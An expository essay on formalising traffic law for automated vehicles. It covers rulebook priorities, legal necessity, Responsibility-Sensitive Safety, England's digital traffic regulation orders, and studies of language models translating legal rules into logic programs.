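A yes-or-no verdict gives a planner too little information. If any speed above the limit counts as one violation, slowing down does not improve the verdict for a car that has already exceeded it. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a rule as a function that scores each possible drive. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation.

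They suggest several scores for a limit of 45 km/h. One is the time spent above the limit, and another is that time multiplied by the largest excess. The table applies them to two invented cars.

| | Car X: 47 km/h for 30 s | Car Y: 75 km/h for 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1 |
| Seconds above the limit | 30 | 4 |
| Seconds × largest excess | 60 | 120 |

Car X is worse by the second measure and better by the third. Most people would probably call car Y more dangerous, but choosing a measure requires a judgement about what the speed limit is for, and the text of the limit doesn't settle that. The measure also affects how an automated vehicle drives. A planner that minimises seconds above the limit might pass a lorry as fast as possible, while one that minimises the excess speed would pass slowly and spend longer in the other lane.

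Censi and colleagues propose scoring collisions by the kinetic energy they transfer to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting somebody still scores better if it brakes as hard as it can.

### A truck in the lane

Suppose a stopped truck blocks an automated car's lane. To pass it, the car must cross a solid line into the oncoming lane, where another car is approaching. The automated car has three options, scored here with 1 for a violation and 0 for none.

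| Path | Endangers the oncoming car | Crosses the solid line | Stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross at once | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Let the oncoming car pass, then cross | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No path scores zero on everything, so the three rules can't all be hard constraints.

Censi and colleagues resolve such conflicts with a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. If the order is complete, the planner compares two paths on the most important rule and picks the one with the lower score, moving to the next rule only if the scores are equal. With safety ranked first, the planner rejects the path that crosses at once on that rule alone. The other two paths tie on safety, so the planner uses the next rule to choose between them.

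| Priorities, highest first | Chosen path |
|---|---|
| Safety, solid line, progress | Wait behind the truck |
| Safety, progress, solid line | Let the oncoming car pass, then cross |

Swapping the two lower rules makes the car cross instead of wait. No order of these three rules makes it cross at once, because letting the oncoming car pass first is safer and no worse under the other two rules. The car would cross at once only if someone added a rule about delay and ranked it above safety.

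The ranking does not allow trade-offs between higher and lower rules. If not crossing the solid line ranks above making progress, the car stays behind the truck however long the delay. Rulebooks also let two rules share a rank, with the developer combining their scores using weights. A long enough wait could then justify a short crossing, but somebody has to choose the weights. Another solution is to have a person decide. German law, for example, lets a remote supervisor approve a manoeuvre.

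Censi and colleagues tried a similar swap on the planning software of nuTonomy, the self-driving developer where they worked. A stationary vehicle left just enough room for the car to pass without leaving its lane. When they ranked staying in the lane above keeping clear of the vehicle, the planned path stayed inside the lane and passed close by. With the opposite ranking, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more space. The rulebook could also leave those two rules unranked, so that neither path counts as better and the developer may pick either. That freedom is harmless for comfort, but for a solid line it would mean that whether a car crosses depends on which company made it.

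### Ranking by blame

A second experiment shows how much can depend on the ranking. The researchers gave the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and couldn't avoid a collision.

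When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it hit another vehicle, because the longer path left more room to brake. After the researchers ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the vehicle coming the wrong way in a harder impact for which somebody else would be to blame.

There is also a principled argument for staying in the lane, though doing so looks like a company protecting itself at other people's expense. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that an automated car owes a duty of care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. On this view, the car shouldn't swerve into the driver in the opposite lane, who had done nothing to cause the danger,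 even if that collision would be gentler.

### What the law says about necessity

In the United States, the law already settles many conflicts between traffic rules and safety. A driver who broke a rule to prevent harm can plead necessity. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to hospital, the judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". D'Amato and colleagues set out Florida's version of this defence, which requires a real and imminent threat of significant harm that the driver didn't intentionally cause. The driver must also have had no reasonable alternative and have prevented more harm than they caused.

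Necessity would probably excuse a car for crossing the solid line to avoid a child who ran into the road. It wouldn't excuse crossing to get past the truck, because nobody risks significant harm if the car waits. The truck may also hide oncoming traffic, and D'Amato and colleagues note that changing lanes into an area the car can't see may count as negligence rather than necessity.

Some traffic rules contain their own exceptions. Where a code forbids crossing into the opposing lane except to avoid a hazard or obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues think a developer may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and let the car pass when it is reasonably safe. A Texas court has likewise held that leaving a lane is not an offence when it is prudent to do so to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. Such exceptions remove the conflict between rules, so an engineer should look for them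 before ranking two rules. Otherwise the ranking might forbid something the law allows. Manas and colleagues describe a system that stores an exception for passing a stalled vehicle alongside the ban on crossing a solid line, so a monitor can record the crossing as justified.

D'Amato and colleagues turn this body of law into a short ranking. The duty of care to every road user comes first, then avoiding harm, then the traffic code. A car may disobey the code only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, and only if no lawful action would avoid the collision and obeying would cause greater harm. When a rule is explicit and no collision is imminent, the car must obey the rule, even if human drivers usually don't.

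They call the principles straightforward to implement, but that seems too optimistic. A driver raises necessity as a defence after admitting the violation, and a judge or jury has time to consider the evidence before deciding. A car has to predict within a fraction of a second whether a collision is imminent and whether braking would prevent it. If it wrongly predicts a collision, it breaks the law unnecessarily.

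### Legal driving and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

If safety comes first in the ranking, somebody has to define it. The best-known definition is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company Mobileye published in 2017. It is a set of rules on distances and reactions that would prevent collisions if everybody followed them. The rule for following another car resembles the German safe-distance inequality with a more cautious assumption:

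```
safe gap = v_rear × t + a × t² / 2
         + (v_rear + a × t)² / (2 × b_rear)
         − v_front² / (2 × b_front)
```

The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at *a* during the reaction time *t* and then brakes gently at *b_rear*, while the front car brakes hard at *b_front*. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

A car can follow RSS and break the law, or the reverse. The table compares the RSS gap with the minimum gap on Chinese highways. The RSS figures use values that Yu and colleagues took from earlier research.

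| Speed of both cars | RSS gap | Legal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 26 m | 50 m |
| 90 km/h | 129 m | 50 m |
| 108 km/h | 180 m | 100 m |

Following another car at 36 km/h with a 30-metre gap is illegal, even though Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) counts it as safe, and the reverse is true of a 60-metre gap at 90 km/h. The large gaps RSS requires come mainly from assuming that the rear car brakes at only about 2.1 metres per second squared and the front car at 7.6. If a developer assumed stronger braking by the rear car, the required gaps would be much smaller.

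RSS was never meant to cover the whole traffic code. For example, a car that crosses a solid line on an empty road endangers nobody and can satisfy RSS throughout. D'Amato and colleagues write that the following distance RSS requires is considerably greater than the duty of care requires, and that too large a margin could stop a car from taking an evasive action that would have worked. In the recordings that Yu and colleagues used, most drivers who changed lanes left less than the RSS distance to the car behind, so their lane changes would be unlawful if a regulator adopted RSS as the test.

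### Who should set the ranking

Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that affect safety and liability, after public debate. Manufacturers would decide the rest. Their own software used about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. The grouping would make the debate manageable for legislators, who could hardly discuss every pair of 200 rules.

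D'Amato and colleagues see no need for new laws, because courts and legislatures have already decided what drivers owe each other. Their argument is strong for imminent collisions, at least in the United States. But appeal courts hear few traffic cases, and a ruling is binding only in its own state. The law is also much less helpful when nobody is in danger. Traffic codes rarely specify how long a car must wait behind a truck, or whether it should pass a parked vehicle closely rather than touch a solid line.

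Developers could learn such priorities from human drivers, as Censi and colleagues allow for some of the less important rules, but the cars would also learn drivers' common violations. D'Amato and colleagues suggest that a developer who thinks a rule hinders traffic without improving safety should raise it with the regulator. The regulator could then set a default for everyone. For example, a car that has waited two minutes behind a stationary vehicle could be allowed to cross a solid line if it detects that the other lane is clear.

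## Publishing local road rules as data

National law obliges drivers to keep to the speed limit, but the local council decides what the limit is on a local street, when vans may unload there and when part of it is closed. An automated vehicle therefore needs this local information even if it has a perfect formal version of the national speeding rule and a sensible ranking of its duties.

In England, councils make most of these decisions through traffic regulation orders, legal instruments that are usually paper documents. According to the Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, a 2018 government study found no standard machine-readable format and no central place to look up the orders. Companies that needed the information were collecting it by hand.

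### A database of the California Vehicle Code

A project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) shows how much a coded traffic law still depends on local facts. Huffman (2023), in *Adapting the California Vehicle Code into a Machine-Readable Database*, rewrote part of the state's code, mostly by hand, as rows of conditions with a verdict. The row for section 22348(b), simplified, looks like this:

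| Road type | Car's speed | Planned action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Over 100 mph | Travelling | Illegal |

The car's planning software sends the database the car's situation and each manoeuvre it could make. The database returns whether each manoeuvre is legal, and the planner gives illegal ones a worse score. It doesn't exclude them, because the car might have to cross a solid line to avoid something in the road. Cities and counties can add to the state code, so the car also needs a map of their boundaries to choose the right set of rules.

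The rows use 60 kinds of condition, and one of them is the speed limit the car has observed. The database can classify 50 mph as illegal where the limit is 45, but the car has to supply the limit. Another condition is whether there is room and visibility to overtake safely, an open-textured question that the car also has to answer.

Huffman reviewed 290 provisions from three groups (driving and overtaking, speed laws, and special stops), which is far from the whole code. Most of them define terms, set fines or give powers to local authorities rather than regulate driving. A few that do regulate driving were too complex to convert. On Huffman's own three-point scale, 66% of the rules were at least slightly vague and 24% were highly vague, though another reader might well have scored them differently.

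The only driving test was a simulation in which a car doing 35 mph came up behind a cyclist on a one-way street with several lanes. The car slowed, changed lanes, passed the cyclist and moved back. Huffman had removed the other vehicles and chosen a situation where few vague rules apply, so although the test shows that a planner can use such a database, it doesn't show that the verdicts would be reliable in traffic.

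### What one digital order contains

Published traffic orders could supply the missing 45. The Department for Transport's *A Tour of the Data Model* sets out the format for England's digital traffic regulation orders, or D-TROs. Each record describes one order and divides it into provisions. Each provision contains one type of regulation with one set of conditions, so an order that changes a speed limit, adds a bus lane and moves some parking bays needs at least three provisions.

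The invented provision below closes a street to traffic when children arrive at school. It uses plain words instead of the format's own field names.

| Software needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Motor vehicles prohibited |
| Exact location | Mill Lane from Church Road to the school gate, as a line on a map |
| Times | Monday to Friday, 08:15 to 09:00, London time |
| Vehicles covered | All motor vehicles |
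| Exemptions | Vehicles with a resident's permit |
| Legal source | Full name of the order, article 3 |
| Dates | Made on 6 May 2026, in force from 1 June 2026 |
| Version | Amends an earlier record, with its reference number |

Even this small rule raises questions that a paper order could leave to common sense. If the order applies on "school days" but the record lists "Monday to Friday", automated cars will avoid the street all August, when the school is closed. The exemption applies to the vehicle, so a driverless taxi can't take a resident home at half past eight, although the council may not have meant to prevent this.

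Councils must choose the measure from a list of more than 70 types, about 30 of which concern the kerb. They often use different names for the same restriction and must translate them into the standard ones. They can also declare a type that isn't on the list, though the Department for Transport wants them to do this only rarely. A car's software would have no instructions for applying an unlisted type.

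Speed limits have their own format. A record can give a number or refer to a national limit, such as the one for single carriageways. In England that limit is 60 mph for a car and 50 mph for a heavy lorry, so the software needs both the local record and the national rule to work out the limit for a given vehicle. One permitted value is just "national speed limit", in which case the user also has to find out the class of road.

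### Why the version matters

Suppose a council's record gives the speed limit on Mill Lane as 30 mph. A car drives there at 29 mph on Tuesday, and on Thursday the council publishes a new version with a limit of 20. If the limit changed on Thursday, the car drove lawfully on Tuesday. If the council was correcting a typing mistake, the limit in the legal order was already 20 on Tuesday, and the car broke it while following official data.

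The D-TRO format labels amendments and error corrections separately, as `amendment` and `errorFix`. A monitor that checks recorded drives therefore has to keep old versions as well as the latest one. It needs the corrected record to determine whether the car complied, and the version the car had at the time to explain any violation. The record also shows what stage an order has reached, so that software doesn't treat a proposal as law and obey a restriction the council might later drop.

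### What is in force in 2026

Section 93 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers require authorities in England and Wales to supply information about their traffic orders. It covers permanent, experimental and temporary orders, special events and speed limits, including orders made before the act. Ministers may use the power only if they consider that the data will help automated vehicles or other driving equipment. The section came into force on 15 May 2026, but it places no duty on authorities until ministers make regulations.

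Those regulations are late. The Department for Transport consulted on a draft in January 2025, as Moran (2025) reported in *Consultation on draft regulations for digital traffic orders*, and GeoPlace (2025), which maintains national address and street data, expected the final version that year. At the end of September 2026, AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* still described them as forthcoming, with about 12 weeks for councils to comply afterwards. AppyWay, which sells software for digital orders, overstates the position when it tells councils that the act already requires digital orders by law.

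The central service is already running, and anyone can use its data for free. Highways News' *Traffic Regulation Orders join the Digital Revolution* reports that over 30 organisations took part in the earlier private trial. Some were mapping and navigation companies, so the number of authorities was smaller. A duty would bring in far more authorities. The government is giving every highway authority in England £37,000 towards the cost, about £5.9 million in all, which implies roughly 160 authorities.

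Companies have pressed for a firm date. TransportXtra's *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs* reports their argument that automated vehicles will be unable to follow road rules without machine-readable orders. Their claim is too strong, because robotaxis already drive in American cities by reading signs and using their operators' own maps. A fairer claim is that each company now has to survey the same streets itself, and again whenever a council changes something.

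Since January 2025, a European Union regulation on real-time traffic information has required road authorities to give access to their digital data on matters such as speed limits, through an access point in each member state. A 2023 directive also requires such data to be made available in digital form, in stages starting with the main routes. Neither law gives the data the force of a traffic order.

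ISO 24315, a series of international documents on managing electronic traffic regulations, covers how rules should get from the authorities that make them to vehicles in a trustworthy form. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The Department for Transport's *TRO-Modelling Key Concepts* commits the British format to following international standards only "where appropriate".

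Cities have gone furthest in publishing rules as data for rented scooters. Los Angeles created the Mobility Data Specification in 2018, and more than a hundred cities have since used it. A city can publish a policy, such as a 10 mph limit on the seafront at weekends, along with the area, hours and vehicle types it covers, and the rental companies' software applies it to their scooters. To change a policy, the city publishes a new one that names the policy it replaces, which preserves the history needed in the Mill Lane example. The specification has no legal force, so cities make it binding through the companies' permits.

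### When the sign and the record disagree

A country road in England without street lights normally has a 60 mph limit. If the council makes a temporary order lowering it to 40 mph during roadworks from 1 to 12 June, the order, the roadside signs and the digital record can differ from one another.

| What happened | Sign | Record | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is in force, but nobody has updated the record | 40 | 60 | The limit is 40 |
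| The order has ended, but the signs are still up | 40 | 60 | The limit is 60 |
| The order is in force, but nobody has put up the signs | None | 40 | The limit is 40, but a court can't convict a driver for exceeding it |

The speed limit comes from the order, and a sign without an order doesn't create a limit. But drivers can't be expected to read orders, so under section 85 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 they can't be convicted of speeding on a road like this unless signs indicate the limit. Under the 2024 act, an automated car commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence for a human driver, so the same results should follow for the car.

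The record has no legal weight in any of these cases. The government's guidance, *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025), describes a digital order as "not a legal document" but an extract from one. The order and the signs prevail over a record that contradicts them, provided the order is in force and the signs are up.

The top two rows of the table look identical from the road, because in both the camera reads 40 and the record gives 60. The car can distinguish them only if it can check how recently the record was updated. If the council confirmed an hour ago that the roadworks finished on 12 June, the sign is probably left over from them. If nobody has updated the record since May, the car can't determine whether the sign still applies. The D-TRO format includes an update that changes only the planned start and end times, and the Department for Transport is working on live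 reporting of temporary orders. These measures will help only if somebody at the roadworks reports when the crew starts late or finishes early.

Until then, the car should keep to 40. If the true limit is 60, this adds one minute over a two-mile stretch, whereas driving at 60 past a road crew could kill somebody. The lower speed complies with both the sign and the record, provided it doesn't hold up traffic unreasonably.

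Other disagreements don't allow such a compromise. If roadworks temporarily reverse a one-way street and the record still gives the old direction, the car has to follow either the signs or the record, or stop. It should follow the signs, because everyone else on the street will, and ask a remote assistant if the signs are unclear. It could also report the mismatch so the council can correct the record for other vehicles.

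Even when the sign is right, a record can expose perception errors. If a car's camera reads 80 where the record gives 30, the camera may well have misread the sign. The Department for Transport's *Transport Data Action Plan* (2026) says digital orders make highly automated vehicles safer, but it gives no measurements. That benefit is plausible, but it depends on how often the records are correct.

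### Digital orders and prescriptive drafting

In England, a council makes a traffic order in the usual way and then publishes an extract from it as data. The Department for Transport doesn't intend the publishing service for creating orders, so this is still the descriptive approach and not yet prescriptive drafting. An official body translates the existing rules, much as in Singapore's technical reference for developers, but in England the body that made the rule also translates it.

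The format could still change how councils draft orders. The Department for Transport concedes that some older orders fit its more limited format badly, and estimates only that the format can encode a "significant majority" of them. Once councils have to publish every new order in the format, they will have a good reason to write orders that fit. They may also have to adapt to later changes, because section 93 lets the regulations refer to a technical standard as it changes over time, and the department warns that it may alter the format without notice.

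Some councils may already be drafting the locations of restrictions prescriptively. AppyWay describes orders in which the written document refers to a map, and an amendment changes the map directly. Where the map is part of the order, the line on it legally defines where a restriction begins and ends, so nobody has to translate "from a point 12 metres north of the junction" into coordinates. The exemptions may still be written in ordinary words that need judgement.

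Local orders are suited to publication as data because most of them consist of a measure, a place and some hours. They are therefore a realistic place to try formal drafting, but success with them would be little evidence that it could work for a duty to overtake safely, which cannot be drawn on a map.

The scooter policies are closer to true prescriptive drafting, since a city can write a rule as data that machines apply directly. This works because the city is dealing with a few companies that have agreed to read the data as a condition of their permits. A council can't set a speed limit that way while drivers of older cars have only the sign to go by. It could, however, give the data record the same legal standing as the written order and keep the duty to put up signs. Councils would then need to check each record as carefully as the order, because a typing mistake in the record would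 change the law.

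## Using language models to translate traffic law

A council can publish a speed limit by filling in a standard record, but no such record exists for a duty to give way or to overtake safely, so people have to translate those rules by hand. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) reports anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder encodes only four or five pages of law a day and runs a serious risk of burnout.

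At that rate, one person could translate a 300-page road code in 60 to 75 working days, which any national government could afford. A company that needed a similar code for each of the 50 American states would need 13 to 16 years of one person's work, not counting checking the results or handling amendments. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can draft a translation far faster. The cost then depends mainly on how many mistakes the draft contains and how hard they are to find.

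### A pipeline for the Highway Code

In the usual pipeline, a language model drafts the formal rule, a formal tool checks it and a lawyer corrects it. In *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed version of this pipeline for the junction rules in Britain's Highway Code. They used Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, to write the rules in Logical English, which software then translates into Prolog.

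1. The model splits a rule into sentences and picks out who must do what, and under which conditions.
2. It fits these parts into sentence templates and writes the formal rule.
3. A syntax checker tests the rule. If it finds an error, the model receives the error message and tries again.
4. The rule runs on small scenarios with known answers, such as a car waiting at a stop sign with no safe gap in the traffic.
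5. A traffic simulation shows how several rules work together.
6. Legal and transport experts review the result.

The evaluation covered four rules and stopped at the syntax check. Three reviewers, who knew logic programming but did not specialise in Logical English, found the model's step-by-step reasoning correct for all four. They judged three translations faithful to the Highway Code, but only one was correct after the syntax check. The checker had flagged errors in two others, and the model fixed neither. More worryingly, the translation of Rule 173 passed the checker at the first attempt, although the reviewers found it unfaithful and missing relevant information.

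A draft of Rule 175 shows how this can happen. The rule tells drivers to stop behind the line unless the light is green. On amber, they may go on only if they have already crossed the line or are so close that stopping might cause a collision. Slightly simplified, the model wrote:

```
the car must stop behind the line
if the light is not green.

the car can go on
if the amber light appears
and (the car has crossed the line
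     or stopping might cause a collision).
```

Amber is not green, so the draft both requires a car one metre from the line to stop and allows it to go on. In the Highway Code, the amber rule is plainly an exception, but the draft doesn't give it priority. A syntax checker can't detect this conflict because both rules are well formed, but a test scenario with that car at an amber light would reveal it.

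Fixing a syntax error can also change a rule's meaning. In another draft, a car had to "give way to traffic on the main road", but the template allowed only "at" before a location. The model added a new template and changed the rule to "give way to traffic at the main road". The location now describes where the car gives way rather than which traffic has priority.

### Matching Chinese law to road scenes

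A car can use a formal rule only if its software can determine when the rule applies. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, from April 2026, Bowen Jian and colleagues tried to automate this step for Chinese traffic law. They split five legal documents into 310 provisions and described road scenes with 227 tags, such as "T-intersection". Each provision was labelled with the tags for the situations it covers, which gave the team the correct answers for testing a language model. The model was then asked to classify whether each tag applied to each provision, a total of about 70,000 yes-or-no questions.

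The team scored the answers in three ways. Recall is the share of the correct tags that the model found, and precision is the share of its chosen tags that were correct. F1 combines them, and is high only if both are high:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

All the results below come from Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models would probably do better. The scores are averages, so the last column doesn't exactly match the formula.

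| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without extra training | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Model with further training on tagged provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Model with passages retrieved from a reference document | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Model with a written definition of each tag | 0.918 | 0.715 | 0.764 |
| Model with a learned cue for each tag | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

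The untrained model found nearly all the right tags, but only about one in five of the tags it chose was correct. Jian and colleagues think it relied on what usually occurs together on real roads. For example, it often added the tag "intersection" or "crosswalk" to provisions that mentioned traffic lights but specified neither. With ordinary further training, the model learned to answer "no" too often, because each provision has only a few tags and "no" is nearly always the right answer for any given tag.

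The team's own method leaves the model unchanged and trains a short cue for each tag, made of numbers rather than readable words. The cue is added to the prompt whenever the question concerns that tag. This raised F1 to 0.804, 29.1 percentage points above the best retrieval method. But definitions in ordinary words reached 0.764, so most of the improvement came from telling the model what each tag means. Written definitions may be the better choice for an official system, because a lawyer can read and correct them.

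Even with the best method, almost a quarter of the chosen tags were wrong. The system retrieves a provision only if all its tags match the scene, so if a provision on traffic lights wrongly carries the tag "crosswalk", a car at lights without a crosswalk never receives the rule. A missing tag makes a rule apply in too many places. Somebody therefore has to check the tags before a car relies on them.

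The team next tested whether the model could work out what a car must and must not do in a given scene. They took 5,897 traffic scenarios from a Chinese dataset and cut them into 104,608 segments. Many segments had identical features, which left 896 distinct combinations of tags. The researchers identified the legal requirements for each combination by hand and compared them with the model's answers. On a measure of shared words, the new method scored 0.733 for required actions and 0.772 for forbidden ones, which was 36.9 and 38.2 percentage points above the best alternatives.

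Finally, they built a live monitor from the same pipeline and tried it on 20 automated driving systems at a national competition. Besides the failures to yield, it detected that 17 of the 20 systems (85%) crossed lane markings illegally, for instance by driving over double solid yellow lines. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. The researchers had designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, so the figure doesn't show how often such systems break the law in ordinary traffic. They give no separate figure for violations that the monitor missed.

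### Twenty rules about a white line

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to translate traffic rules directly into Prolog. The 20 rules come from German court decisions on one road marking, the solid white line. The model works through four stages in response to a single prompt. It first identifies the driver, the action, the conditions and whether the action is forbidden. It then describes the scene in ordinary words, converts that description into logic, and writes out the code with a short explanation.

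The scene description is there because traffic rules leave out what every driver knows. One of the 20 rules forbids a driver on a road with a solid white line to use the oncoming lane when overtaking. In plain words, the model's Prolog version is:

```
overtaking is prohibited if
    the driver and the vehicle ahead are in lane 1
    and lane 2 is next to lane 1 and carries oncoming traffic
    and a solid white line separates the two lanes
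    and the driver would overtake by using lane 2
```

The court's rule doesn't mention adjacent lanes, but software needs information about them. Such background facts can be wrong in other situations. The model assumed that a solid white line separates opposing traffic, but the line can also mark the edge of the road, where another of the 20 rules allows drivers to cross it. The Prolog version avoids this mistake only because it lists the oncoming lane as a condition.

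The four-stage prompt produced 15 correct translations, a direct request produced 12, and a request that started from a loose form of Logical English produced 11. This is weak evidence that the stages help, because the four-stage prompt and the direct request differed on only five rules. The four-stage prompt was correct on four of them and the direct request on one, a split that chance could easily explain. However, the direct request included 19 worked examples and the four-stage prompt had none.

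Some errors were small but serious. The direct request turned a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left into one for traffic doing both. All three methods failed on a rule about narrow lanes, which forbids drivers from starting to overtake if they would have to cross the line to finish. Zin and colleagues also found that the model tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a ban with no time element, and that it didn't consistently set priorities between conflicting rules. For vague terms it often created a label such as `safe_distance` without defining it, so the rule looked finished when its hardest term was still undefined.

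### Evidence from privacy and telecommunications law

Legal experts examined a translation more closely in *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026). The researchers used a customised version of ChatGPT-5 to translate Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, into PROLEG, a relative of Prolog designed for legal reasoning. Article 6 lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data.

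The errors the experts found would be hard for a programmer to notice. Under the GDPR, a company's demand for consent to unnecessary processing as a condition of its service is one factor among others in deciding whether people consented freely. The model left out the words "inter alia" and turned this factor into an automatic test. It also narrowed "vital interest" to life and physical integrity, and added a condition about an "EU legal mandate" that isn't in the source text. A similar mistake in road law could treat rain as proof that a speed was unlawful, when the law makes it only one consideration in choosing a speed. The study lists types of error but gives no error rate, and it covers one article and one model.

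Horner and colleagues tested six OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two DeepSeek models (V3 and R1) on 22 passages about complaints, taken from an Australian telecommunications code. They compared some of the results with 52 rules that experts had written. The best precision for complete rules was 80.56%, but that setup matched only 29 of the 52 rules. The best recall was 69.23%, or 36 rules. Every setup they compared labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly, so the difficulty was mostly in the rules' conditions.

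Many problems were inconsistencies between passages. One provision lets a company close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a fact for this, roughly "the company complied with clause 8.2.1(c)", but none of the rules they wrote for that clause established it, so that way of closing a complaint could never apply. The models also used different names, such as `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`, for what should have been one fact, and software treats those as unrelated. When the researchers supplied a list of earlier names, the models reused them more, but often in the wrong places. Traffic codes are full of cross-references and shared terms, so translating them one section at a time is likely to cause the same problems.

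### What syntax checks and similarity scores miss

A syntax check would accept "and" in place of "or", a missing exception, or a condition that nothing can satisfy. Scores based on similar wording, such as the word-overlap score Jian and colleagues used, have a different weakness. The table applies that kind of score to two possible answers when the correct requirement is "keep at least 50 metres behind".

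| Model's answer | Word-overlap F1 | Legally correct? |
|---|---|---|
| keep at least 100 metres behind | 0.83 | no |
| stay 50 metres or more back | 0.33 | yes |

Jian and colleagues also used a score that gives credit for paraphrases, on which their method reached 0.590 for required actions and 0.695 for forbidden ones. But this score doesn't reliably distinguish two sentences that differ only in a number, which may be the most important part of a traffic rule.

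Comparing a draft with an expert's translation is better, but it assumes that the expert's version is the only right one, and human teams often formalise the same law differently. In the Australian study, the experts had written three rules for a passage where the models typically wrote six more detailed ones, and the scoring counted the extra rules as errors. Some models also lost marks for including a duty towards customers who ask for urgent treatment, which the text supports but the experts had left out.

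A more useful test is whether the translation gives the right verdicts. Lawyers can write test cases, especially borderline ones, and compare their own answers with the program's. A developer could also obtain two independent translations and use software to search for a situation where their verdicts differ. A lawyer would then decide that specific case, such as whether a particular car may continue through an amber light. This method would miss mistakes that both translations share.

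These studies measured accuracy, not the hours people spent correcting drafts, so they can't show how much faster the whole process is than four or five pages a day. To find a missing "inter alia", a lawyer has to read the source text closely, which is also a large part of translating it by hand.

### Whether capable models make formal law unnecessary

Formalising the traffic code may seem unnecessary if a language model can read the whole code and judge a drive directly. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this idea on rules with chained exceptions by giving models the full rules and the facts of a case, then asking for a verdict. In an invented law on spacecraft crews, pilots need a licence and 500 flight hours. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, but anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt.

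In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 such cases correctly. It repeatedly rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours, apparently because it treated the exemption for experience as depending on age. A prompt that warned about exceptions reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. In April, Opus 4.6 got 67 cases right with the original prompt, while Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each got all 68 right. On 20 harder insurance cases, GPT-5.4 scored 19 or 20 depending on its settings, and Opus 4.7 scored 18.

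The other models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini. Stronger models have come out since and probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study comes from Aethis, which is deploying its own rule engine. The engine's perfect score on these cases means only that its answers matched the company's own encoding of the rules.

The risk that a language model will misread a self-contained rule is therefore becoming a weak reason to insist on formal law. But a regulator also needs the same drive to get the same verdict next year. In the study, Opus 4.6 improved by six cases between March and April, although its name hadn't changed and no update had been announced, while Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 correct cases to 60. If a regulator used such a model to judge driving, a manoeuvre could become unlawful without any change in the law. Keeping a fixed copy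 of a downloadable model would prevent silent updates, but Horner and colleagues got varying output even with settings meant to make it reproducible.

A formal rule gives the same verdict on the same data every time, even when the rule is wrong. This consistency is still useful because once somebody finds the mistake, they can correct it and recheck every verdict that depended on it.

People also need to see how software reached a verdict, which a logic program can show. A language model can write out its reasons, but these may not be what produced the answer, according to research cited in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026). The paper compares several ways of using OpenAI's GPT-5 on 100 American tax cases.

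| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 translates the law and the case into Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 translates only the case, using hand-made Prolog for the law and five worked examples | 86 | 9 | 5 |

When GPT-5 wrote all the Prolog itself, it gave no answer in a third of the cases, mostly because the program failed to run properly. About 20% of the answers it did give were wrong, not much better than the 24% when it answered directly. Translation helped o3, an earlier OpenAI model, much more, raising its right answers from 56 to 75. The best results came when people had written the formal version of the law. With that version, even GPT-4.1 got 87 cases right.

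This comparison is biased towards hand-made formal law, because the statutes were edited to remove ambiguity when the tax cases were created, and the correct answers came from the same Prolog version that the models received. Even so, the same models did better with the formal version than without it, which counts against the idea that better models make a good formal version pointless.

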